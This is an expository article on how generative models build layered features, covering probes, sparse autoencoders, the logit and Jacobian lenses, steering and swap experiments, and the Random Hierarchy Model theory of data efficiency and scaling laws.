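# How generative models learn layered features, from word associations and image patterns to entities and social context

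## Features, layers and how researchers read them

Generative models are neural networks that produce data, mainly text and images. The two most common kinds are language models, which write text, and diffusion models, which make images. Engineers train each kind on one narrow task. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and a diffusion model removes noise from an image. Researchers find numerical patterns inside trained networks that track nouns, faces and anger, even though nobody told the networks what these are. Researchers call these patterns features.

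A network processes its input in a series of steps called layers, and researchers have long expected features to grow more complex from one layer to the next. Yoshua Bengio's 2009 monograph *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* described this progression for images, from edges to parts to whole objects. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized what the units of an image classifier respond to. Early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Lecture slides by Zhong (2026), *Layerwise structures of embeddings*, still present this as the general rule for deep networks. However, the classifier learned from photographs that people had labeled with the names of objects, so its training signal already included the whole-object categories. Generative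 models don't need such labels, and whether their features follow the same progression is a separate empirical question.

### Prediction, denoising and the transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, summed over the text:

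$$L=-\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The loss at each position in the text is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss.

Denoising works on the same principle. A program mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into a picture $x$ to get $z = ax + b\varepsilon$, and the network estimates the noise from $z$. The loss is the squared error, $\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(z)\|^2$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the noise level, so $z$ can be anything from a nearly clean picture to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and uses the network's estimates to remove a little noise at a time. Most image generators also receive a caption, which names some of the picture's contents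 but does not mark which pixels show them.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are many recent image generators. A transformer keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the start it holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. Each layer then makes two additions. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step called normalization,

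$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position it can draw on. In a language model, these are the current and earlier positions. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies over. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labor in which attention routes and combines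 information, while MLPs transform features and retrieve facts. After the last layer, a fixed "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and these scores determine the prediction.

Layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have contributed. A deep layer can therefore carry both a word's spelling and a judgment about the whole paragraph. Earlier contributions remain unless later components cancel them. Calling a layer "syntactic" or "semantic" is best understood as describing what is easiest to find there.

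### Features as directions

Where, in a list of several thousand numbers, is something like gender or royalty? The usual answer is that each corresponds to a direction. The classic illustration comes from word2vec, a 2013 method that gives every word a vector on the basis of the words around it in text. In these vectors the step from *man* to *woman* roughly equals the step from *king* to *queen*, so that

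$$\textit{king} - \textit{man} + \textit{woman} \approx \textit{queen}$$

The step is a pattern across all the numbers in the list, and no single number stands for gender. Moving along it changes the word's gender but not its royalty. The example makes the result look a little better than it is, because the nearest vector is often *king* itself, and the usual test excludes the three input words from the candidates.

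For transformers, researchers generalize this into the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation, the vector a network computes at a given layer for a given input, is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i$$

Here each $\phi_i$ stands for one concept and $\alpha_i$ for its strength on the current input. The projection $\phi_i^{\top}h$ estimates that strength. Barez and colleagues hold that a feature should match a concept and that strengthening or weakening the feature should change the model's behavior in the corresponding way. They find good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such directions, but the strong version, that all do, has counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces and computations that depend on nonlinear combinations. Treating features as directions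 is therefore only an approximation, useful in some settings.

A related hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks store far more features than an activation has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular ones, which interfere with each other somewhat. Superposition would explain why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, though researchers disagree about how hard single neurons are to interpret. It is not the only possible explanation, since the survey cites work in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to give each feature its own.

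### What makes a feature more abstract

When people call one feature more abstract than another, they may mean that it responds the same way when the surface form changes, like a feature for dogs that responds to *dog*, *hound* and the French *chien*. They may instead mean that it depends on wide context, as a feature for sarcasm can depend on the whole preceding paragraph. Or they may mean that the network builds it out of simpler features, as a face detector might combine detectors for eyes and mouths.

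These properties often occur together, but a feature can have one without another. Some language models track the number of characters in the current line of text, which depends on dozens of tokens but changes with almost any change of spelling. A feature shared by *big* and *large* stays active when one word replaces the other, but it needs only one word of context. A detector for *photoperiodism*, a word that a model may receive in several pieces, is built from simpler parts but tied to one exact spelling. An experiment that measures one of these properties therefore cannot establish whether a feature has another.

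The sentence "Maria thanked the nurse who had lied to her brother" contains several levels at once.

| Level | In the sentence | A change that leaves it intact |
|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | *Maria*, *nurse*, *lied* and so on | Any change to the other words |
| Phrases | *the nurse who had lied to her brother* is one unit, the object of *thanked* | *pilot* in place of *nurse* |
| Who did what to whom | Maria thanked the nurse; the nurse lied to the brother | *The nurse who had lied to her brother got Maria's thanks* |
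| Social situation | Gratitude toward someone who deceived a relative | *Maria sent flowers to the doctor who had misled her son* |

Readers have to infer the upper levels of meaning. *Her brother* may be Maria's brother or the nurse's own. Maria may not know about the lie, or it may have been a kind one. A language model's activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at *nurse* cannot contain the lie. Up to that word the scene is an ordinary thank-you, and the model can represent the odder situation only from *lied* onward. Researchers looking for that situation inside the model therefore have to choose the right token position as well as the right layer.

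### Depth, training time, noise and size

The claim that simple features come early and complex ones late can refer to four different orderings. The first is depth, from the first layer to the last in one pass through a finished network. The second is training time, measured across checkpoints, which are copies of the network that engineers save during training. Every checkpoint has all the layers. The third is noise level in image generation, where one finished network runs repeatedly to turn static into a picture and uses all its layers at every step. The fourth is model size, which is compared across separate networks.

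Orderings by training time, layer depth and denoising step are easy to confuse because in each, the simple often seems to come before the complex. Barez and colleagues report that features for individual tokens form earlier in training than abstract ones, but an abstract feature could form late and still sit in a middle layer rather than a deep one. Likewise, if the rough layout of a picture settles while the noise is still heavy, this doesn't show whether shallow or deep layers handle layout. Researchers often give depth as a percentage when comparing networks of different sizes, because layer 20 is near the end of a small network and near the beginning of a very large one.

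### Probes, and the gap between readable and used

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to test whether they can read some property from them. Suppose they collect thousands of sentences like the one about Maria, record the activation at the last word in some layer, and label each sentence by whether the thanker or the thanked person told the lie. They then fit

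$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains the information in a form that a linear map can extract. Repeating the test at every layer shows how the probe's performance changes with depth.

A probe is itself trained, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers rather than a transformer, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary received a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with random tags, so the control score measures how well the probe can memorize. A probe with one hidden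 layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but they differed in selectivity, the gap between the real and control scores. Selectivity was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear one.

Hewitt and Liang found that probes for parts of speech were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but more selective on the second, 31.4 to 26.0. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task that gives each word a random label. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe can do well there by memorizing words. Ranking the layers by accuracy alone could easily have misled researchers about the depth at which ELMo best represents parts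 of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) endorsed controlled baselines but objected to the design of control tasks. Under a control task, *love* is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best solution to such a task is to memorize a list of words and their labels, which makes it an odd benchmark for language. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes on random representations.

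Even a flawless probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe on a model's final layer to predict the right answer, using only trials the model had answered wrongly. In one setting the probe reached an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, so the right answer could usually be read from the final layer even though the model had given a different one.

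*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) made the comparison for individual features. The experimenters split a true-or-false probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, then ranked them by their weight in the probe and by the model's sensitivity to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

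Models can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes transformers that count objects in images. The experimenters used patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. At the objects' positions in the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but patching had no effect. Probe results across layers can therefore mislead researchers about where a computation happens, as well as overstate it.

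*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear map can recover the broader category a concept belongs to, and found that it could in all four models studied. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the resulting directions only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. An encoder $E$ turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. For each activation the loss is

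$$\|h-D(z)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,\qquad z=E(h)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, which discourages using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers use this sum instead of the more natural count of nonzero entries because the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot tell which direction reduces it. They also fix the length of the dictionary directions. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink $z$ and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser. To learn what a feature stands for, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs have in common.

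The method has recovered millions of features from large models, but it can distort the balance between general and specific ones. Barez and colleagues describe "absorption", in which a general feature fails to respond because a narrower one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not respond to *short* because a separate feature for *short* responds in its place. Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. A feature that responds to *bank* in every sense may usefully split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but it may also split into several that detect only the bare token, which is no improvement. The number of abstract features a layer seems to have therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. It also depends on the autoencoder's random starting point. When researchers retrain an autoencoder from a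 different one, often fewer than half of its features reappear, though broad groups of related features are more stable. The survey recommends treating any dictionary as one workable decomposition among several.

A crosscoder extends the method by learning one dictionary shared across several layers or models, so researchers can follow the same feature from one to another.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

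Lenses translate an activation into words from the model's vocabulary. The simplest, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ directly to an intermediate activation. It needs no training or labels, but it assumes that middle layers arrange information in the same way as the last one, which is roughly true near the output and less true in earlier layers. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, fitted so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. Because of this fitting, the readout tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

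The Jacobian lens makes the correction differently. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Imagine a tiny nudge to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. For small nudges a matrix describes the shift, namely the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number. Let $y_s$ stand for the final-layer vector at position $s$. Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of positions in which $s$ is not earlier than $t$:

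$$J_\ell=\underset{s\ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The output is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts. When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the method reduces to the logit lens. If a middle layer represented the social situation in the sentence about Maria, a word such as *betrayal* could appear in the list even though it isn't in the text.

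Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the advantage of using a Jacobian over the tuned lens in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The tuned lens relies on regression, which picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept by the time the model reaches its last layer. A Jacobian measures the model's response to a change too small to trigger that further processing.

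Averaging has consequences of its own. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, note that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, and they work out what survives. For a direction $v$ of unit length, the strength of the lens's response is a product,

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ its steadiness over the following tokens and $\rho_c$ its similarity across contexts. The topic of a document does well on steadiness because it hardly changes from one token to the next. Word type changes constantly, and so it tends to average out. The lens therefore favors features that are high-level in the sense of wide context. If parts of speech are missing from its readouts in the middle layers, this may reflect the averaging and need not mean that the model has dropped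 them.

The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token of their own. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether early layers lack such content or hold it in a form that the lens misses. The readout is an unordered list, so *nurse*, *lie* and *brother* would all fit the sentence about Maria without showing who lied to whom. Nanda expects missed concepts and false positives in practice, although his team replicated the core results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that on this much smaller and older model the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and leave open how their findings change with model size, so the evidence for the lens is stronger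 in large models than in small ones.

### Steering and swap experiments

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the feature and watch the output. The simplest intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, $h \leftarrow h+\alpha v$. The direction can come from a probe, a dictionary or a lens. It can also be the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it grants. The opposite intervention removes whatever part of the activation lies along $v$:

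$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^{\top}v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

If performance on some task then drops, the model was probably relying on that part.

A swap experiment exchanges one concept for another. Gurnee and colleagues take the lens directions for a source word and a target word, put them side by side in a matrix $V$, and compute how much of each the activation contains, $c=V^{\dagger}h$. The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ allows for the fact that the two directions may overlap. They exchange the two numbers in $c$, an operation written $\sigma(c)$, and put the result back:

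$$h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, *soccer* was at the top of the readout. On its own this is only a correlation, because the readout could reflect a choice that the network makes elsewhere. When the researchers swapped the *soccer* direction for the *rugby* direction in the activation, leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged, the model answered rugby.

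A successful intervention shows that a direction can influence behavior, but not that it is the model's only representation of the concept or the one it normally uses. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once or work through pathways the model does not normally use, and that a direction found with one set of prompts may fail on another. Failed interventions are also ambiguous, because a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network can sustain the behavior.

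## Why data built from nested parts rewards layered features

If generative models learn to represent phrases or eyes without labels, these features must help with prediction, and a realistic amount of data must be enough to find them. The second condition is hard to meet because there are so many possible inputs. There are about 280 trillion ways to fill 16 positions with 8 symbols, and real sentences and pictures are longer and more varied. A learner that treated every input as a separate case would see only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Learning is possible only if what the learner finds in one input also applies to others.

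Nesting is one kind of structure in data that could lead models to learn layered features. In images, edges make up an eye, and eyes and a mouth make up a face. In text, words make up phrases, and phrases make up clauses. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) notes that grammar books already drew sentences as trees in the nineteenth century. To measure how much nesting helps, researchers need data in which they know every level. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced an artificial source of such data, the Random Hierarchy Model.

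### The Random Hierarchy Model

A program generates each example from the top down:

1. It picks one of $n_c$ class labels.
2. It replaces the label with a string of $s$ high-level symbols. Each label has $m$ such strings, and the program chooses among them at random.
3. It replaces each high-level symbol with a string of $s$ symbols from the level below, again choosing among $m$ options.
4. After $L$ rounds of replacement it outputs the lowest-level symbols, $d=s^L$ of them.

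The network receives the final string and must predict its class. Each level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols, and the $m$ strings that can stand for one symbol are its synonyms. The program draws the rules at random once and then fixes them. No string of $s$ symbols has two different parents, so anyone who knew the rules could trace any output back to its label unambiguously.

Generating one example takes $1+s+s^2+\dots+s^{L-1}$ replacements, with $m$ options each time. The number of possible inputs is therefore

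$$N = n_c\, m^{(s^L-1)/(s-1)}$$

Deep networks need far fewer examples than this. Cagnetta and colleagues trained them on sets of different sizes and recorded when the error on new inputs fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. This happened at about

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

The exponent in the first formula grows with the length of the string, and the exponent in the second only with the number of levels. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, four synonyms per symbol and strings of two ($n_c=v=8$, $m=4$, $s=2$), the numbers are:

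| Levels $L$ | Length of input | Possible inputs | Examples needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 128 |
| 3 | 8 | 131,072 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.6 billion | 2,048 |

Doubling the length of the input quadruples the examples needed, but it roughly squares the number of possible inputs. At four levels, a network that had seen one input in four million could label nearly all the rest. The formula for $P^*$ holds best when $m$ is large, so the last column is only approximate.

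### Finding synonyms by counting

Suppose that a hidden symbol $A$ has the spellings *ab* and *cd*. Once the program has arrived at $A$, it chooses between them at random, whatever happened higher up. The choice of spelling therefore carries no information about the class, and at any fixed position

$$P(\text{class}\mid ab)=P(\text{class}\mid A)=P(\text{class}\mid cd)$$

A learner that doesn't know the rules can find synonyms by counting how often each pair of symbols occurs with each class. If 30% of the inputs that begin with *ab* belong to class 1, and so do 30% of those that begin with *cd*, but only 12% of those that begin with *ac*, then *ab* and *cd* are probably synonyms. Comparing the percentages for the other classes makes this guess more reliable. The learner can then replace both pairs with a single symbol, $A$. Once it has grouped all the pairs, an eight-symbol string becomes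 a string of four new symbols, and the learner can group pairs of those in the same way. Three rounds of grouping lead from eight symbols to the label.

The number of examples this takes depends on how much the true frequencies differ between pairs that are not synonyms. Within one class, a given pair can arise at a given position through about $m^L/(mv)$ different chains of choices. Because the rules are random, this number fluctuates from pair to pair, by a relative amount of about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. Sampling noise can hide the difference. Out of $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ belong to the class and show the pair at that position, so the measured frequency has a relative error of about $\sqrt{n_c m v/P}$. Setting the error equal to the difference gives

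$$\frac{n_c m v}{P}=\frac{mv}{m^L}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P=n_c\,m^L$$

This is the number the experiments found. In the three-level example, 512 training examples contain each combination of class, pair and position about twice on average.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the correlations. They built a version of the data with the same nesting, but with rules that spread every string of symbols evenly over the classes, so that counting strings does not help predict the class. They then trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, and matched the architecture to the tree. The error stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Nested data is learnable only if the parts also produce correlations that a learner can detect before it knows the whole.

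Real networks learn by gradient descent rather than by counting. But Cagnetta and colleagues showed that, for a simplified network that reads a single patch of the input, the first gradient step depends on the data only through such counts. With enough data, the step changes the network's response to synonyms by the same amount. Extending the argument to all layers is harder. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn stand-ins for the rules of one level from inputs and labels alone, and that these are enough to learn the whole hierarchy. The proof covers training one layer at a time, as Gaitonde and colleagues note, whereas engineers normally train all layers together.

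### What depth adds

A network with a single hidden layer has no later hidden layer to combine the groups it finds. Cagnetta and colleagues trained such networks on two-level data and found that they learned the task only after seeing a sizable fraction of all possible inputs. The number of examples they needed grew in proportion to $N$, which is 8.6 billion in the four-level example above.

Depth reduced the amount of data needed only when the network also learned features. Researchers can set up a network so that its weights barely move from their random starting values, which lets it fit the training data without forming new features. Deep networks trained in this "lazy" regime needed an amount of data that grew exponentially with input length, even when their architecture matched the tree.

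To check whether the features were the ones that the theory predicts, the experimenters exchanged synonyms in the input and measured the effect on each layer. Let $f_k(x)$ be the activation of layer $k$ on input $x$, let $x'$ be the same input with its level-$l$ synonyms exchanged at random, and let $y$ be an unrelated input. The sensitivity is

$$S_{k,l}=\frac{\langle\|f_k(x)-f_k(x')\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|f_k(x)-f_k(y)\|^2\rangle}$$

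A layer's sensitivity to exchanging synonyms is zero when the exchange leaves the layer unchanged, and about one when it disturbs the layer as much as a completely different input would. In a four-layer convolutional network trained on three-level data, the second layer and all later ones became insensitive to exchanges at the lowest level. In general, insensitivity to level $l$ began at layer $l+1$. The extra layer is needed because a single linear map cannot in general give all the synonyms of a symbol the same output. Sensitivity and error dropped at the same training set size.

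This result precisely defines one kind of abstraction, which is staying the same when the surface form changes. It also distinguishes depth from training time, because the levels sat in different layers but all became insensitive to such changes at the same training set size. In this task, the correlation between the lowest symbols and the label is the weakest because they are farthest apart in the tree. Once there is enough data to detect it, the levels above are easy to learn.

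It is less certain whether such numbers apply to photographs. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels ($L$) and 5 to 15 synonyms ($m$). The formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. The range is wide and nobody has measured $m$ or $L$ for photographs, so the agreement is only a rough check.

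### From class labels to the next token

Language models train without labels. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) had the network predict the last token of a string from the other tokens instead of predicting a label. Synonyms earlier in the string have the same statistical relation to the last token, so a learner can group them as before. In ordinary text, *the nurse* and *my old teacher* both tend to come before verbs such as *said*, which could lead a model to treat them alike without anyone labeling them as noun phrases.

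Distance now matters more. The last token correlates most strongly with its immediate neighbors, which share its parent, and less with tokens that share only a grandparent or a more remote ancestor. If the nearest common ancestor lies $\ell$ levels up, the typical correlation and the training set size at which it rises above the sampling noise are

$$\tilde C_\ell\simeq\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3m^{2\ell-1}}},\qquad P_\ell\simeq\frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}$$

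where $f=m/v^{s-1}$ is the share of possible strings that the rules use. With the numbers from the table, $f$ is one half, and the thresholds for the first three levels are 64, 1,024 and 16,384 examples. Each level takes $m^2$, or 16, times as much data as the one before, because moving the common ancestor up by one level adds a random choice on both branches of the tree.

A limited training set therefore works like a limited context window. The model can learn to use only the part of a long text whose correlations with the next token stand out from the noise. With more data, it can use more of the text and reconstruct deeper hidden symbols. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on three-level data, the loss fell in steps, at roughly the predicted training set sizes. Transformers with a shorter context followed the same curve, then stopped improving at the step their context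 allowed.

They also tested the link between data and context on real text, using Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles split into single characters. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell with distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-1.4}$. The theory predicts that using a context of length $t$ takes data proportional to $t^{2.8}$, so doubling the useful context takes about seven times as much text. Learning curves for different context lengths fell onto a single curve when rescaled by this rule.

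The amount of data a network needs to learn each further level also depends on its architecture. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks with simplified transformers that had attention but no MLPs. For each further level, the transformers needed $m^2$ times as much data and the convolutional networks only $m$ times as much, or 16 against 4 in the running example. The rules of the Random Hierarchy Model are the same at every position, and a convolutional network reuses its filters across positions, so it can apply the synonyms it has found near the last token everywhere else and then work with hidden symbols whose correlations are stronger. To isolate this effect, they trained networks with the same local connections but separate filters for each position. These networks at first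 improved like the convolutional ones, then slowed to the pace of the transformers. The comparison favors convolutional networks by design, since their filters matched the branches of the tree exactly, so it is weak evidence about which architecture suits real text. Favero (2025) shows in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that diffusion models can also learn such data, from a number of examples that grows only as a power of the input length.

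A model that misses the upper levels can still produce plausible short passages. Gaitonde and colleagues study trees in which every node takes a random color different from its parent's, and only the colors at the bottom are visible. If each node has enough branches, a generator with a limited context almost always produces a sequence that couldn't come from any correctly colored tree, even though each stretch looks right. They compare this to a program whose functions each compile but do not work together. A generator can avoid the problem by keeping track of its place in the tree, which requires working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

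### Predicting scaling laws from text

The loss of a language model falls roughly as a power of the amount of training text, a regularity called a scaling law. In the Random Hierarchy Model this curve is the sum of many steps, one for each level. Real text has no sharp levels, but the same reasoning can still predict the exponent, as Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, found. Their theory needs two measurements of the text. One is how fast the uncertainty $H_n$ about the next token falls toward its limit $H_\infty$ as the number $n$ of visible earlier tokens grows. The other is how fast the correlation $C(n)$ between two tokens falls with the distance $n$ between them:

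$$H_n-H_\infty\sim n^{-\gamma},\qquad \|C(n)\|\sim n^{-\beta}$$

With $P$ training tokens the sampling noise is about $P^{-1/2}$, so the model can use correlations up to a distance $n^*\sim P^{1/(2\beta)}$. Putting this distance into the first formula gives the loss:

$$\mathcal L(P)-H_\infty\sim P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values were $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$, which give an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, they were 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore remove about 35% of the avoidable loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. The learning curves of transformers trained from scratch matched these exponents within the margins of error over most of the range tested.

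The evidence has some weak points. There are too many possible contexts to determine $\gamma$ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests it is a property of the text. The tests also reached a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while commercial models work with contexts thousands of times longer.

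The formula doesn't refer to a tree. Its success supports the claim that more data lets a model use longer contexts, but text could have these statistics without being built from nested symbols. Layers matter because the derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that count word sequences.

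### Hidden symbols in the layers of a transformer

The theory suggests that each layer of a trained transformer works out one more level of the tree. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested this in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* in November 2026. They trained a five-layer transformer on five-level data, with 32 symbols in each vocabulary, eight synonyms per symbol and 32 tokens per string. Each string's tree has 63 symbols, including the tokens. For each layer and position, they fitted the activation as a sum of contributions from all 63 symbols, which shows which symbols the activation encodes.

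The first two layers matched the prediction. Before any layer ran, each position held only its own token. After layer 1, every second position encoded the parent of the pair ending there. After layer 2, every fourth position encoded the grandparent of the last four tokens, and the positions in between kept the most recent parent, which still matters for what comes next. Layer 3 added the symbol above eight tokens, as predicted, but also part of a level that should have appeared only in layer 4, and it kept some older symbols longer than expected. So even with perfectly layered data and exactly enough layers, the network did not assign one level to each layer throughout.

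Symbols high in the tree govern long stretches of text, so a layer that encodes them should change slowly from token to token. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured this by averaging the similarity between a layer's activations at two positions, for each distance between them. In the trained transformer, the similarity fell in steps at distances 2, 4 and 8, where one hidden symbol ends and the next begins. The steps appeared one by one during training, each when the loss reached the corresponding stage.

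This measurement doesn't require knowing the tree, so unlike the fit to hidden symbols, it works on real text. In five open language models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3-8B, similarity over long distances grew with depth. Features from sparse autoencoders also stayed active over longer runs of tokens in deeper layers, although the trend leveled off or reversed slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Shuffling the tokens' positions removed most of the growth in run length, so the growth did not arise merely because deep features are active more often. But part of the similarity reflects the average activation over the whole text. After subtracting that part, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that similarity roughly plateaued in the second half of the models instead of rising steadily. These measurements show that deeper features tend to depend on wider context, but not that the features stay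 the same when the wording changes, which the synonym test measures.

### How far real language departs from the model

Several assumptions of the Random Hierarchy Model are false for language. In the model, every string has the same tree shape, every rule is equally likely, and no string has two readings. Synonyms are always interchangeable, whereas *big* and *large* are not (a *big sister* is not a *large sister*). The rules also ignore context, and Cagnetta and Wyart note that such rules cover most but not all of the sentence patterns in natural languages. The results may depend on some of these simplifications and not others.

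In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) removed the fixed shape and the ban on ambiguity. In their version, a symbol can turn into either two or three lower symbols, so a learner can't tell in advance where one unit ends and the next begins. The string *abc* may come from a single rule, or *ab* may form a unit and *c* may belong to the next one. People have the same difficulty with *The complex houses married soldiers*. Most read *the complex houses* as a noun phrase until they reach *married* and have to reread *houses* as the verb.

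Counting still works, because true units correlate with the label more strongly than accidental neighbors do. For units of three, the learner must first subtract the contribution of the pairs inside them. If $p_2$ is the probability that a symbol splits in two, and $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the numbers of two-part and three-part rules per symbol, the predicted requirement is

$$P^*\simeq\left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L} v\,m_3\,m_2^{\,L-1}$$

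When both kinds of split are equally likely, each further level multiplies the data needed by $8m_2$. This is more than the factor of $m$ for fixed trees, but the total still grows only as a power of the typical sentence length. Convolutional networks and transformers both followed the predicted scaling. When the grammar was so ambiguous that some sentences fitted several labels, the convolutional networks reached the lowest loss possible for any classifier. However, Parley and colleagues tested only the task with labels, and every word in their grammar still sits at the same depth. Real clauses can contain other clauses, as in *the nurse who had lied to her brother*, so some words lie much deeper than others.

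Earlier experiments cited by Cagnetta and colleagues found that neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently prefer a hierarchical grammar when a simpler rule without hierarchy also fits the training data. Data from the Random Hierarchy Model reward hierarchy so strongly that they cannot show whether a network has this preference.

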